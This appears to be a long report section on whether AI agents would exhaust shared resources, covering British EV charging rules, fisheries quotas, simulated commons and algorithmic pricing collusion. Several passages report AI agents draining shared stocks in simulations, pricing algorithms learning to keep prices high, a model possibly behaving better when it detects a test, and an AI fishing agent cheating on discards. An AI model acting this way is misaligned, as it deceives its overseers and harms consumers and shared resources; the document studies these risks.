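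Electric cars charging at the same time could overload a local network. In the network of 120 homes, 30% ownership means 36 cars. A typical home charger draws 7 kW, so all 36 cars charging at once would draw about 250 kW. The smaller of the two transformers that the researchers simulated for this network can handle only about 100 kW, though not every car charges every night. The paper's subtitle, "A Real-Life Demonstration", slightly overstates the evidence, since the charging was real but the overloaded networks were simulated.

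Samende and colleagues call the effect "herding", meaning that many automated devices act at the same moment because they follow the same signal. Each of these chargers followed a tariff that the supplier had set in advance, and the low price did not rise as more cars charged. None of the chargers was a learning agent or was trying to get ahead of its neighbours.

A learning agent on the same tariff would presumably have found the same cheap hours. In the two-household example, the price rises with demand, so an agent can infer from its costs that others are active. A fixed tariff does not provide this information. More intelligent chargers would therefore not prevent the peak unless someone also changed the price signal or gave the chargers a reason to avoid charging at the same time.

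### A delay of up to ten minutes

Britain already has a rule meant to stop electric car chargers from all switching on or changing power at once. The UK government's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) requires a home charger, by default, to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before it starts charging or changes its power. A company can remotely adjust this limit, up to 30 minutes, and the owner can cancel the delay.

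The rule exists because electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. A sudden jump in demand is as disruptive as the sudden loss of a power station. Sygensys estimated the size of such a jump in *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a report for the company that then ran Britain's grid. Forecasts at the time put 12 to 26 million electric vehicles on the road in 2035. If just 2% of their chargers switched on together, demand would rise by 1.7 to 3.6 gigawatts (GW) at once.

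Sygensys considers this significantly worse than the power cut of August 2019, which left more than a million customers without electricity and disrupted more than 500 train services. Sygensys is a start-up that sells technology for managing demand, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its multiplication is easy to check. The 2% is an illustration, and the report doesn't estimate how likely such an event is.

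The current grid operator, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), has similar concerns. Slides published by NESO list price steps in tariffs among the risks to the grid and describe half-hourly prices as too coarse to produce the smooth demand NESO needs.

If the delays are spread evenly over ten minutes, a jump of 3.6 GW becomes a rise of 0.36 GW a minute, which gives the operator time to respond. Sygensys still expects rapid rises of several gigawatts once enough demand follows prices.

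But the delay barely lowers the peak at one in the morning. Suppose every car on a street needs three hours of charging and is scheduled to start at 00:30. With the delay, the last car starts by 00:40, and all the cars then charge together until 03:30, as they would have without the delay. If half the cars charged before 02:30 and the other half afterwards, the peak would be half as high and everyone would still pay the cheap rate. Someone would have to divide the cars into groups, or the agents would have to learn to take turns.

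Spreading out the start also has a less obvious drawback. The grid operator monitors household devices through meter readings that lag slightly, so its information is wrong while a large fleet is changing its power. Akoury and Scheper (2025), of the consultancy DNV, modelled these errors for the year 2035 in *Operational Metering Requirements*. They assumed that a fleet of chargers reaches full power in 30 seconds without the delay and in ten minutes with it.

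In their scenario with the most household devices and a reading every ten seconds, the errors exceeded NESO's tolerances 7,960 times a year with the delay and 4,680 times without it. The delay made the errors much smaller but also made them last longer, and NESO can tolerate less error the longer it lasts. It can tolerate an error of 1,800 megawatts for one second, but only 50 megawatts for thirty seconds. The model assumes that every such device takes part in the market that NESO uses to balance the grid, so these counts are probably closer to a worst case than a forecast.

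Network companies also have doubts about the rule. In *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?*, an undated Energy Innovation Basecamp note that sets out the problem for innovators, they say they expect heavier charging to require a different approach. They worry, among other things, that many owners might override their chargers at the same time. They point to Australia as a possible model, because the power available to a plugged-in car there varies with the network's spare capacity.

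### What limits automated users of electricity

Samende and colleagues propose something close to that. The local network operator would regularly allocate a capacity to each aggregator, based on its past demand and the current state of the network. The proposal divides this capacity into bands:

| Aggregator's demand, as % of its allocated capacity | Band |
|---|---|
| 0–40 | Low |
| 40–70 | Ideal |
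| 70–100 | High |
| Over 100 | Critical overload |

The operator would pay the aggregator a fixed fee for each kilowatt-hour that stays below its allocation, and extra for spreading its cars' charging more evenly. An aggregator that exceeded its allocation could lose part of the payment, though the operator could waive the penalty when the network had spare capacity. The allocation therefore works as a quota that rises and falls with conditions. The paper describes the design as effective but reports no measurements of the bands in use, so the design is still a proposal.

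The third premise of the argument, that nothing else will limit what AI agents take, doesn't fit electricity in Britain well. Households pay for what they use, chargers have to include the delay, and operators monitor the network and can intervene. But the Strathclyde simulations show that having a limit isn't enough. The night tariff was a price, yet it produced the peak because every car had information about the cheap hours but not about the other cars.

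The rules also have gaps for large fleets. The UK government's consultation *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) found that some companies had read the owner's right to cancel the delay as permission to switch it off permanently. The government proposed limiting each override to one charging session. It also wanted to extend the delay to heat pumps, other electric heating and home batteries.

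But the same proposals exempt any device that is responding to instructions from a load controller, a company that adjusts many households' devices remotely. Such an exemption makes sense because a grid operator that needs help within seconds can't wait ten minutes for it. However, devices under one controller are also the most likely to change their power use at the same time. A software error, or an agent that has learned a bad habit, could then affect the whole fleet at once.

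In response, the government plans to license companies that control household devices. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (August 2026) proposes requiring licences from March 2028. It would exempt companies whose control benefits only the consumer and provides no service to grid operators or wholesale traders. A company that moved charging to the cheapest hours purely to reduce its customers' bills might therefore need no licence, although charging at the cheapest hours caused the herding in the trial. The wording of the exemption was still open for comment.

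More people will have a reason to set their devices to follow electricity prices. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Clean Flexibility Roadmap Update* (2026) reports that more than 11.3 million smart meters had moved to half-hourly settlement by mid-June. Under this system, suppliers pay for the electricity their customers use in each half-hour, which encourages them to offer tariffs that vary over the day. Britain's public research funder has offered up to £25 million for innovation in flexible household demand, including the use of AI. Learning agents may well take over some of the scheduling that fixed rules do now.

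For British electricity, the third premise is therefore mostly false, though a weaker version is plausible, in which the limits exist but don't account for users' effects on one another. Even that version leads to congestion rather than exhaustion. A badly designed tariff or an exempt fleet could overload transformers and, in a bad case, contribute to a blackout. Afterwards the supplier can change the tariff and the regulator can end the exemption, and apart from any damaged equipment, the network has as much capacity as before.

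## Fisheries: who decides the catch and where AI comes in

Fish stocks are the usual example in warnings about AI and shared resources, with some reason, since an overfished stock can take decades to recover. But in most large commercial fisheries, before a boat leaves port, other people have already decided how much it may land. The third premise, that nothing else limits what AI agents take, therefore depends on who sets these limits and whether they hold.

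### From the survey to the quay

In a regulated fishery, government scientists first estimate how many fish there are from research catches, landing records and samples of the fish's ages, a process called stock assessment. Managers then set a total allowable catch, the most that all boats together may land in a year, and divide it among countries, fleets or individual boats. The skipper decides where and when to fish for the boat's share, and inspectors check what comes ashore.

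Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Strategies* (2019) describes a traditional two-step method in which scientists assess the stock and managers then negotiate catch limits. The second step leaves room for politics. In November 2026 Canada's fisheries minister faced a decision about cod off the south coast of Newfoundland, a stock at its lowest level on record. VOCM's *Minister says it's Unlikely South Coast Cod TAC Will Go Against the Science* (2026) reports that the minister considered it unlikely the total allowable catch (TAC) would depart from the science. Canadian law leaves the choice to the minister, so no one can guarantee that the limit will follow the science.

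Some governments reduce this discretion by agreeing in advance on a harvest control rule, a formula that turns the estimated stock into a recommended catch. Norway and Russia manage Barents Sea cod this way. Russia's participation in ICES, the international council that advises on North Atlantic fishing, stopped in 2022, and Russia formally left in December 2025. Scientists from the two countries have kept using the agreed methods and rules in their yearly advice, according to the *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2026* (Howell, Aune and colleagues, 2026).

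AI has a part in several of these decisions, though a small one in those that fix the amount:

| Decision | Who makes it | Main uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| How many fish are there? | Government scientists | Reading fish ages from images, forecasting |
| How much may all boats land? | Ministers or international bodies | Research in simulation |
| Where and when does a boat fish? | Skipper or company | Finding fish, predicting their movements, planning routes |
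| Did the boat obey the rules? | Inspectors | Sorting camera footage, spotting untracked ships |

Tuna gather under floating objects, so fleets set thousands of rafts adrift, each with a buoy that measures the fish below by sonar and reports by satellite. Precioso and colleagues (2022), in *TUN-AI*, trained a model on these readings and ocean data to judge whether a raft had more than 10 tonnes of tuna beneath it, and it was usually right. A ship with this information can go straight to the rafts likely to have that much tuna beneath them.

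Other tools work against overfishing. Cameras on deck record the catch, and image recognition picks out the footage that a human inspector should watch. From 2028 the European Union will require cameras on boats of 18 metres or more that are at high risk of breaking its rules against discarding fish. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues used neural networks to find ships in satellite radar images. About three quarters of the industrial fishing vessels they detected did not appear in public tracking data. Many of those were probably fishing legally, since not every boat has to broadcast its position.

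There is no known case of an autonomous agent deciding how much a real fleet catches, but a private company could leave such decisions to software without announcing it. Where a quota applies, the software could decide how to use the quota but could not change its size.

### Learning agents that set the limit

Researchers have trained AI agents to set the total catch, so far only in simulation. Each agent chooses for the whole fishery, more like a social planner than like the competing boats in the earlier experiments. A good one would strengthen the limits on everybody else.

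*Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* is about walleye, a freshwater fish, in the lakes of Alberta. Walleye numbers are hard to predict because a lake occasionally produces far more young than usual. In the simulation, this happens in one year out of 40 on average and multiplies the number of young by 10 to 30. The agent uses a yearly survey, with typical errors of 10%, to decide what share of the catchable fish people may take.

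The researchers compared two versions of the agent against simpler rules. One rule takes the same share every year. Another, based on Canadian government guidance, forbids fishing when the stock is below a lower threshold, allows the full share above an upper threshold, and raises the share in a straight line between the two. They also tuned that rule's three settings by computer. The table gives the average scores for three possible aims over 1,000 simulated years. Scores are comparable only within a column.

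| Rule | Largest total catch | Steady catch | Catch of large fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share every year | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canadian rule, standard settings | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Canadian rule, tuned settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Agent that sees the stock only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Agent that sees the stock and the average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For the first two aims, the agents did no better than a well-tuned simple rule. For the third, which counts only large fish, the agent that was given the average weight of the fish scored about 30% more than any other rule. When a huge young generation arrived, this agent avoided fishing for years while the fish grew, then sometimes took about three quarters of the catchable fish at once.

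The agent arrived at that catch only after six million simulated years of training, and a manager would need great confidence in the simulator to approve it.

Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023), in *Pretty darn good control*, tested a similar agent in four model fisheries. They compared it with the constant share and with constant escapement, a rule that takes every fish above a fixed stock level and none below it. The results depended on how complicated the fishery was:

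- With a single species close to a tipping point, the agent rediscovered constant escapement, and the constant share did considerably worse.
- With three interacting species, one of them fished, all the methods did about equally well.
- With two of the three species fished, the agent beat both rules.
- It kept its lead when the growth rate of one fished species also halved over a century, a crude stand-in for climate change.

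In the last of these, the simple rules did worse mainly because many of their runs ended early. A run ended when any species fell 90–95% below its natural level. Taking a smaller constant share prevented most of these crashes but greatly reduced the catch. The agent avoided this trade-off by adjusting its catch of one species based on the numbers of the others.

In both studies, the agents' clearest gains came when they could use information that the simple rules ignored, such as the fish's weight or the state of other species. A simple rule that used the same information might do nearly as well. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues also gave their agent exact counts of every species and assumed that boats would follow its decisions perfectly, advantages that no real manager has.

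The designer also has to decide how much to penalize a collapse. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues subtracted points for a near-extinction, and more points the earlier it came. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) describes an example fishery in which the agent's only reward is the harvest. Such an agent could exhaust a slow-growing stock if it gave little weight to future harvests.

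Companies sometimes let agents keep learning while in use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a hotel pricing system that kept updating its estimates during live operation, where a mistake costs the hotel some money. A fishing company could do the same with a tool that recommends fishing grounds, since every trip provides new data and a bad recommendation wastes only fuel. The tool would learn how to catch fish faster, but someone else would decide the total catch.

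### The state of the world's fish

Those who decide the catch vary greatly in how reliable they are. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports the latest figures from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), published in June 2026. Of the 2,665 stocks assessed, 62.4% were at sustainable levels and 37.6% were overfished. The FAO calls a stock overfished when it is too small to produce the maximum sustainable yield. Most overfished stocks have not collapsed.

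The sustainable share was 64.5% two years earlier. Wyke (2026) points out in *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026* that the FAO also changed its methods and added stocks, so fishing may not account for the whole drop. The longer-term trend is also downward.

The world's wild catch has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s and was about 92 million in 2024, according to FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026). But as the logistic lake showed, a steady catch is weak evidence of how many fish remain.

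Fisheries vary widely around the average. Just over 91% of assessed tuna stocks are at sustainable levels, compared with 45.7% of stocks in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Larger stocks also tend to be at sustainable levels more often, which is why sustainable stocks supply 72.6% of assessed landings. Manuel Barange, who directs the FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that "the biggest problem is insufficient management of fisheries", though people like to blame illegal fishing. Tuna is valuable enough to pay for surveys and negotiations, but managing a cheap fish such as Senegal's sardinella the same way could cost more than the fishery can afford.

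For the third premise, this means that having a quota is not enough. Over a third of assessed stocks are overfished, many of them in waters where governments have fishing rules.

### How Canada lost its cod

The best-known failure of this kind happened off Newfoundland, where local and foreign boats had fished for cod for almost five centuries. In the 1950s and 1960s, European factory trawlers began to catch, process and freeze cod at sea. The yearly catch of northern cod, the main stock, peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and then fell sharply. In 1977 Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles, which put most of the stock under its control. From then on, the fishery had surveys, government scientists and a total allowable catch.

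The scientists' estimates were badly wrong. The estimates relied partly on how much commercial trawlers caught per hour, which can stay high while a stock shrinks if the fish gather in dense schools, as cod do. The crews were also getting better at finding the fish.

Inshore fishermen, who waited for the cod to come to the coast, noticed the decline earlier. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992* says that their association commissioned its own report in 1986 or 1987, which suggested that the government was overestimating the remaining cod by more than 100%. An internal government review confirmed this in 1989, and scientists recommended cutting the quotas by half, but the federal government ignored their advice. To protect jobs, officials had often raised quotas above what the scientists proposed.

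By 1992 breeding-age cod had fallen to about 1% of their former level, and in July the government closed the fishery. According to Newfoundland and Labrador Heritage's *Cod Moratorium*, the closure put about 30,000 people out of work, and increasingly efficient technology was among the causes of the decline.

*Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) describes two ways the errors led to overfishing. Optimistic assessments produced yearly catch limits that were too high, and optimistic long-term forecasts encouraged companies to build more fishing capacity than the stock could support. The extra capacity probably made the limits harder to correct, since a minister who halves a quota idles boats and fish plants that people built in good faith.

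People still disagree about how to divide the blame. Chisholm accepts that the science was weak but argues that politicians manipulated it to justify the oversized fleet. Schrank and Roy recount that officials first blamed the environment. John Crosbie, the minister who announced the closure, told angry fishermen, "I didn't take the fish from the God damned water". But The Independent's *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?* describes a 2019 study by George Rose and Carl Walters, who argue that the government underestimated the role of overfishing and overestimated natural causes such as starvation. Owens's *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?* reports that, according to a model built from catch records since 1508, better decisions in earlier decades could have kept the fishery going to this day.

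Northern cod took more than thirty years to recover. In June 2026 the government placed the stock in its "healthy zone" and raised the quotas by 55%, according to VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in 'Healthy Zone'* (2026). The neighbouring south-coast stock, the one awaiting the minister's decision, has not recovered. The government's efforts to rebuild it have failed, according to Fagan's *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (2026).

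People did all this without AI, in a rich country with a quota system and professional scientists. Better software might have helped the scientists notice the decline, but it might equally have helped the trawlers find the last schools, keeping their hourly catch looking healthy for another year or two.

### Creeping fishing power

Fisheries scientists call the trawlers' gradual improvement technological creep. Each year, better engines, nets, sonar and navigation let the same boat catch a larger share of a stock in the same time. Palomares and Pauly (2019), in *On the creeping increase of vessels' fishing power*, reviewed published estimates and arrived at an increase of roughly 2–4% a year.

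These small yearly gains compound. At 3% a year, a boat's fishing power after 20 years is 1.03²⁰, or about 1.8 times what it was. The effect on the stock depends on how the fishery limits its boats. In the earlier example, 16 boats on the logistic lake each catch 1% of the fish per year. The table assumes the rules fix only the number of boats, and shows where the stock would settle at the fishing power the boats would have after 20 years.

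| Creep per year | Fishing power after 20 years | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 60 | 9.6 |
| 2% | 1.49 | 41 | 9.6 |
| 3% | 1.81 | 28 | 8.0 |
| 4% | 2.19 | 12 | 4.3 |

At 2%, the fleet ends up with the same catch as at the start, but the stock is a third smaller. At 4%, the catch falls by over half and the stock by four fifths, even though nobody has added a boat or broken a rule.

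A limit on the catch works much better. If the boats may land at most 9.6 tonnes a year, the stock stays at 60 tonnes whatever equipment they buy. After 20 years of 3% creep, nine boats could land the whole quota, so better equipment leaves boats idle and lowers costs.

But creep can also mislead the people who set the quota. If scientists judge the stock by the catch per day at sea, they could miss a decline. With creep of 3% a year, the catch per day could hold steady for 20 years while the stock fell by 45%. Scientists can correct for creep if they know the rate, or use research surveys that fish the same way every year.

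AI could add to the pressure on fish stocks most directly by telling skippers where the fish are, which increases a boat's fishing power just as better gear does. This could happen without autonomous agents or any failure of cooperation among them. Suppose such tools raised creep on the lake from 3% to 5% a year. After 20 years, each boat's fishing power would be 2.65 times the original, and the 16 boats together would take 42% of the fish each year. The fish population grows by at most 40% a year, even with plenty of room, so the stock would shrink until fishing stopped being profitable, at about 7.5 tonnes. The 5% is an assumption, though. Palomares and Pauly's estimate predates the current tools and doesn't isolate AI's contribution.

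Software that only saves fuel has a similar effect under open access. If route planning cuts the cost of running a boat by a tenth, the fish stock at which Gordon's fleet stops growing also falls by a tenth, from 20 tonnes to 18.

### Do quota shares protect fish?

Even a sound catch limit can set off a race. If the fishery closes once the fleet has landed the total, each skipper tries to catch as much as possible before then, and buys bigger engines and better sonar to do it. Skippers would want AI tools for the same reason. Quota shares are meant to end the race by guaranteeing each holder a fixed percentage of the total. A skipper with a share can fish when prices are good, and if shares are permanent and tradable, they become more valuable as the stock gets healthier.

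Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) provided the best-known evidence in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* They examined catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which used tradable shares by the end. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its past maximum. By 2003, fisheries with shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest.

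Critics have questioned both the measure and the comparison. A low catch can mean that managers cut the quota to let the stock recover, or that buyers lost interest in the fish. Governments also tend to introduce shares in valuable, well-studied fisheries that might have done well anyway. Costello and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing similar fisheries, but this method can only account for differences that were recorded.

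Later studies that looked at other measures found smaller effects. Chu (2009), in *Thirty years later*, examined 20 stocks before and after the introduction of tradable shares and found that twelve improved and eight continued to decline. Essington (2010), in *Ecological indicators display reduced variation in North American catch share fisheries*, found that shares mostly made catches and fishing pressure steadier from year to year, with little change in their average levels.

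The history of northern cod fits the critics' view. Canada's large trawler companies had held fixed shares of the cod quota since the early 1980s, but the stock still collapsed because the total quota was far too high. Shares can remove a skipper's reason to race for fish, but they can't correct a bad estimate of the stock or make a minister accept a good one.

If an AI agent ran a boat with a guaranteed 2% share of the quota, it would have no reason to start fishing before other boats, and its owner would mainly want it to keep costs low. It could still try to cheat, for instance by discarding small fish to make room for more valuable ones, so it would need the same cameras and inspections as a human crew.

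### Where the limits are weak

The third premise is most plausible where no authority sets a total catch or nobody can enforce it. On the high seas, outside any country's waters, governments manage fish stocks through regional organisations whose members have to agree on the limits. The tuna figures show that this can work for a valuable fish. But Down To Earth's *UNOC3*, which covers the FAO's 2025 review, reports that deep-sea species and migratory sharks are under significant pressure.

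Small-scale fisheries often have no catch limits and no formal stock assessment on which to base them. Their crews are less likely to buy elaborate AI systems, although a phone app that predicts where fish will gather could spread quickly. Industrial ships that fish illegally could use the same tools as legal ones, and trawlers could in principle evade inspectors with the same satellite tracking that inspectors use to find them.

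The squid fishery in the southwest Atlantic may be the closest real match to this report's scenario. Each season, hundreds of industrial ships from several countries gather just outside Argentina's waters, where no regional organisation sets a catch limit. Their operators can afford advanced software and have a strong incentive to use it. Squid live for only about a year, so a fleet that takes too many in one season leaves few to breed, and nobody has the authority to stop it in time.

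## What a simulated commons can and cannot show about a real one

No known fleet lets an autonomous agent decide how much to catch, so any prediction of what such agents would do to the squid off Argentina has to rely on simulations. Simulations support some kinds of prediction better than others.

### Possibility, mechanism, remedy and frequency

A simulation might show that an outcome can happen, what mechanism produces it, which changes make it more or less likely, or how often it will happen in the real world.

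One run is enough to show that something can happen. In the orchard experiment, Perolat and colleagues found that agents can keep getting better at collecting apples without ending up with more of them, although it had been reasonable to assume otherwise. The shared energy reserve simulation showed that a model may drain a reserve even after reading that it is finite and shared. Developers can use results like these to decide what to check for.

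Finding the mechanism requires comparisons. In the orchard, the runs with a single agent suggested that competition caused the collapse, and the runs without the beam suggested that the beam caused the recovery. But a comparison rules out only the explanations that someone thought to test.

Simulations are good for comparing remedies, because researchers can change one thing and run everything again. If the same mechanism operates in a real resource, the effect may go in the same direction, but it probably won't be the same size. For example, conversation cut overuse by 21% in GovSim, but that doesn't justify expecting the same reduction from giving trawlers a shared radio channel.

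Simulations can't show how often real AI agents would exhaust a shared resource. Almost every group emptied the energy reserve in the scarcest main condition, but the researchers chose that condition. If 1% of real deployments resembled it and the rest were safe, agents would empty about 1% of real reserves, and if half resembled it, about half. Running more simulations wouldn't reveal how many real deployments resemble it.

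Perolat and colleagues wrote that their model, like standard game theory, is "reductionist". Real users of a commons bargain, try to build consensus and appeal to local officials, but the agents in the orchard can do none of this. The researchers hoped mainly to give theorists new ideas, though they also thought some of their findings applied readily to people.

*Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024), a review that shares an author with the orchard paper, recommends using such simulations to discover which factors matter and to make predictions to test on people. It also points out that people learn fast and reason about consequences, while a learning agent usually starts from a random neural network. No simulation of this kind yet explains why conversation helps human groups as much as it does.

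### Which way the simplifications push

Most simulated commons omit the same features of real ones. Some of these omissions make depletion look more likely than it is, and others less likely.

| Simplification | Depletion in the simulation is probably | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few users | Too low | Each user bears a larger share of the damage it does |
| Identical users | Too low or too high | Copies may agree easily, or all rush at once |
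| Nobody can leave | Too high | Real boats stop fishing when they lose money |
| Nobody can join | Too low | Profits attract new boats |
| Harvesting costs don't rise with scarcity | Too high | Scarce fish usually take more time and fuel to catch |
| Prices don't rise with scarcity | Too low | A higher price makes the last fish worth catching |
| No regulator | Too high where limits work | A quota can stop the agents in time |
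| Exact knowledge of the stock | Too low | Real users can overfish by mistake |
| A known last round | Too high | Nobody has a reason to save fish for later |
| A short run with a hidden end | Too low | A slow decline may not show |
| A goal that mentions only the user's own take | Usually too high | Real operators also have laws and a reputation to consider |

Prices and costs show how hard it is to add these up. In Gordon's fishery, new boats stop entering when the lake holds 20 tonnes of fish, because fishing is no longer profitable. If the price of fish doubled as they became scarce, boats would keep entering until only 10 tonnes remained. A simulation without costs exaggerates the danger, but one with costs and a fixed price may understate it.

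The effect of making users identical is the least clear. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that their design leaves out randomness and differences between users, both of which are known to make overuse worse. But identical language models may also reason alike and all rush to take the resource, as Yuan and colleagues suspected in GovSim. In the orchard, unlike in most of these tests, each agent sees only a window 20 squares deep and 21 wide, so it can't tell how many apples remain elsewhere.

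The length of a run alone can decide the result. When demand for the energy reserve was 1.1 times peak regrowth, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between days 8 and 12, so a one-week test would have shown no problem.

Nobody has measured how large most of these biases are, so we can't calculate their net effect, but we can check them against a particular case. Leaving out the regulator is realistic for the squid fishery but a serious mistake for electric cars in Britain. A simulation of the fishery that assumes a fixed number of boats and an exact count of the squid is probably too optimistic.

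### Sensitivity to wording

Language-model agents add another difficulty because their behaviour depends on how the task is described. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments in which models played the same game differently when only the story around it changed.

*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually clear example because it simulates a real place, the basin of the Amu Darya river in Central Asia. Nine farming households along the river decide each year how many fields to irrigate. Those upstream get water first, and whatever is left flows into a lake with fish. The study used real data on the river's inflow, simulated 100 years, and varied how the households made their decisions.

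In one version, a language model played each farmer and was told to be altruistic, balanced or purely self-interested. The table shows the poorest household's final budget in the simulation's currency.

| Model | Altruistic | Balanced | Self-interested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1,204 | −2,792 | −7,133 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −2,250 | −1,438 | −5,250 |
| QwQ-32B | −970 | −1,504 | −1,215 |

A self-interested instruction made the worst household debt about six times as large with DeepSeek-R1, but only about a quarter larger with QwQ-32B. Shi and colleagues say that self-interested instructions did worse across the models, with one exception, but their own figures are less consistent. With QwQ-32B, the balanced instruction left the poorest household deeper in debt than the self-interested instruction did.

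In another version, the language model first described the situation as a game and then chose a move. It usually gave the farmers a choice of "high" or "low" irrigation, and even under "low" it never chose zero fields. Households kept paying to irrigate as their money ran out. The list of options caused much of what looks like a tragedy of the commons.

Shi and colleagues also replaced the language model's choices with an equation for each farmer's payoff and a program that finds an equilibrium. Without a tax on water use, only the three households furthest upstream prospered. With a tax, all nine did, ending with between 4,042 and 4,620, although the river and its inflow were the same. The finding that a tax helps is plausible, but the simulation can't show which of these outcomes the real basin would have.

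### When a model recognises the game

A simulation may also make a model look more careful than it is. GovSim has been public since 2024, and the right answer in its main version is always 10 tonnes per agent, so a newer model could have learned that answer from its training text. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would for a real client.

The Claude agents that went bankrupt to protect a store that couldn't run out were evidently responding to a familiar story. But familiarity doesn't guarantee restraint, because the orchard game has been public since 2017 and the GPT-6 models still stripped the orchard in every trial of one version.

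Researchers could change the numbers as a simple check for remembered answers. If the fish population in the five-user lake grew by half each month instead of doubling, the safe catch would fall from 10 tonnes per user to less than 7. Agents that still took 10 tonnes would empty the lake in the third month, and one likely explanation would be that they had remembered the original answer. Researchers could also remove the fishing story and hide the shared stock among an agent's routine tasks.

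### From simulated sellers to petrol stations

Pricing algorithms are the best precedent for a warning that began in simulations and that researchers later examined in the field. The warning was that programs setting prices for competing firms would learn to keep prices high without being told to.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two simulated sellers of similar products. Each unit costs 1 to supply. Competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. Each seller is a Q-learner, like the agents in the orchard, but it uses a table of estimates instead of a neural network. It chooses among 15 prices based only on what both sellers charged in the previous period. There are 225 possible situations with 15 prices to evaluate in each, so it has 3,375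 estimates to learn.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, until neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the result as

(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

so 0 means full competition and 1 means that the sellers do as well as a monopolist. Across the settings for learning and exploration, the average was between 0.70 and 0.90. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. It fell close to the competitive level when the sellers couldn't remember past prices or cared little about future profits.

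To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller then cut its price too, and both prices later climbed back. The forced cut cost the first seller 3–4% of its discounted profits on average. They concluded that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting.

This result is encouraging for a commons, because sellers who keep prices high sell less than they otherwise would, and fishing companies that did the same would leave more fish in the sea. The simulated sellers learned restraint that the Q-learners on the doubling lake did not, perhaps because a bad month doesn't destroy a market. The pricing research is therefore a precedent for testing a laboratory warning in the field, but it doesn't support the claim that agents will deplete a shared stock.

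### Objections to the simulated sellers

The finding of high prices has held up better than the explanation that sellers sustain them by punishing undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in nearly the same way. Prices again settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and again dropped and recovered after a forced price cut. But they also dropped and recovered after a forced price increase, which a seller trying to deter undercutting has little reason to punish.

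In 914 of the pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so the recovery after a cut is weak evidence of punishment. A one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the researchers calculated that a seller's best plan against its partner's fixed strategy would have earned 17.5% more on average. The sellers never found that plan because they had stopped exploring. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* attributes the high prices to imperfect exploration, as do Abada and Lambin, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025).

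A researcher who sees a group of fishing agents return to small catches after one greedy month should be similarly careful. Forcing an agent to take less than usual would also help. If the others react the same way, they probably aren't punishing greed.

Another objection was that the algorithms learned slowly. At the midpoint of Calvano and colleagues' settings, learning took 850,000 periods on average. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) points out that a million periods would last more than a century for petrol stations that change prices about once an hour. Frick's more modern algorithm needed about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years of hourly prices. In 36% of the tests, sellers using it did learn punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable, so the dispute about punishment remains unresolved.

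It is also unclear whether real firms use anything similar. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is common in commercial pricing. Calvano and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and warned that what a seller learns in a simulator may help little against a different rival.

### What happened in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used the software, so they inferred this from public price data. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain how in a shorter article of the same name.

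The researchers looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

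Stations that buy software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having more ambitious managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted, reasoning that head offices help their stations pay for new technology. Using these predictions, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

The increase occurred only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. (In an earlier draft, Assad and colleagues estimated a 28% rise for pairs of stations.) After all the stations in a market had adopted, they also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

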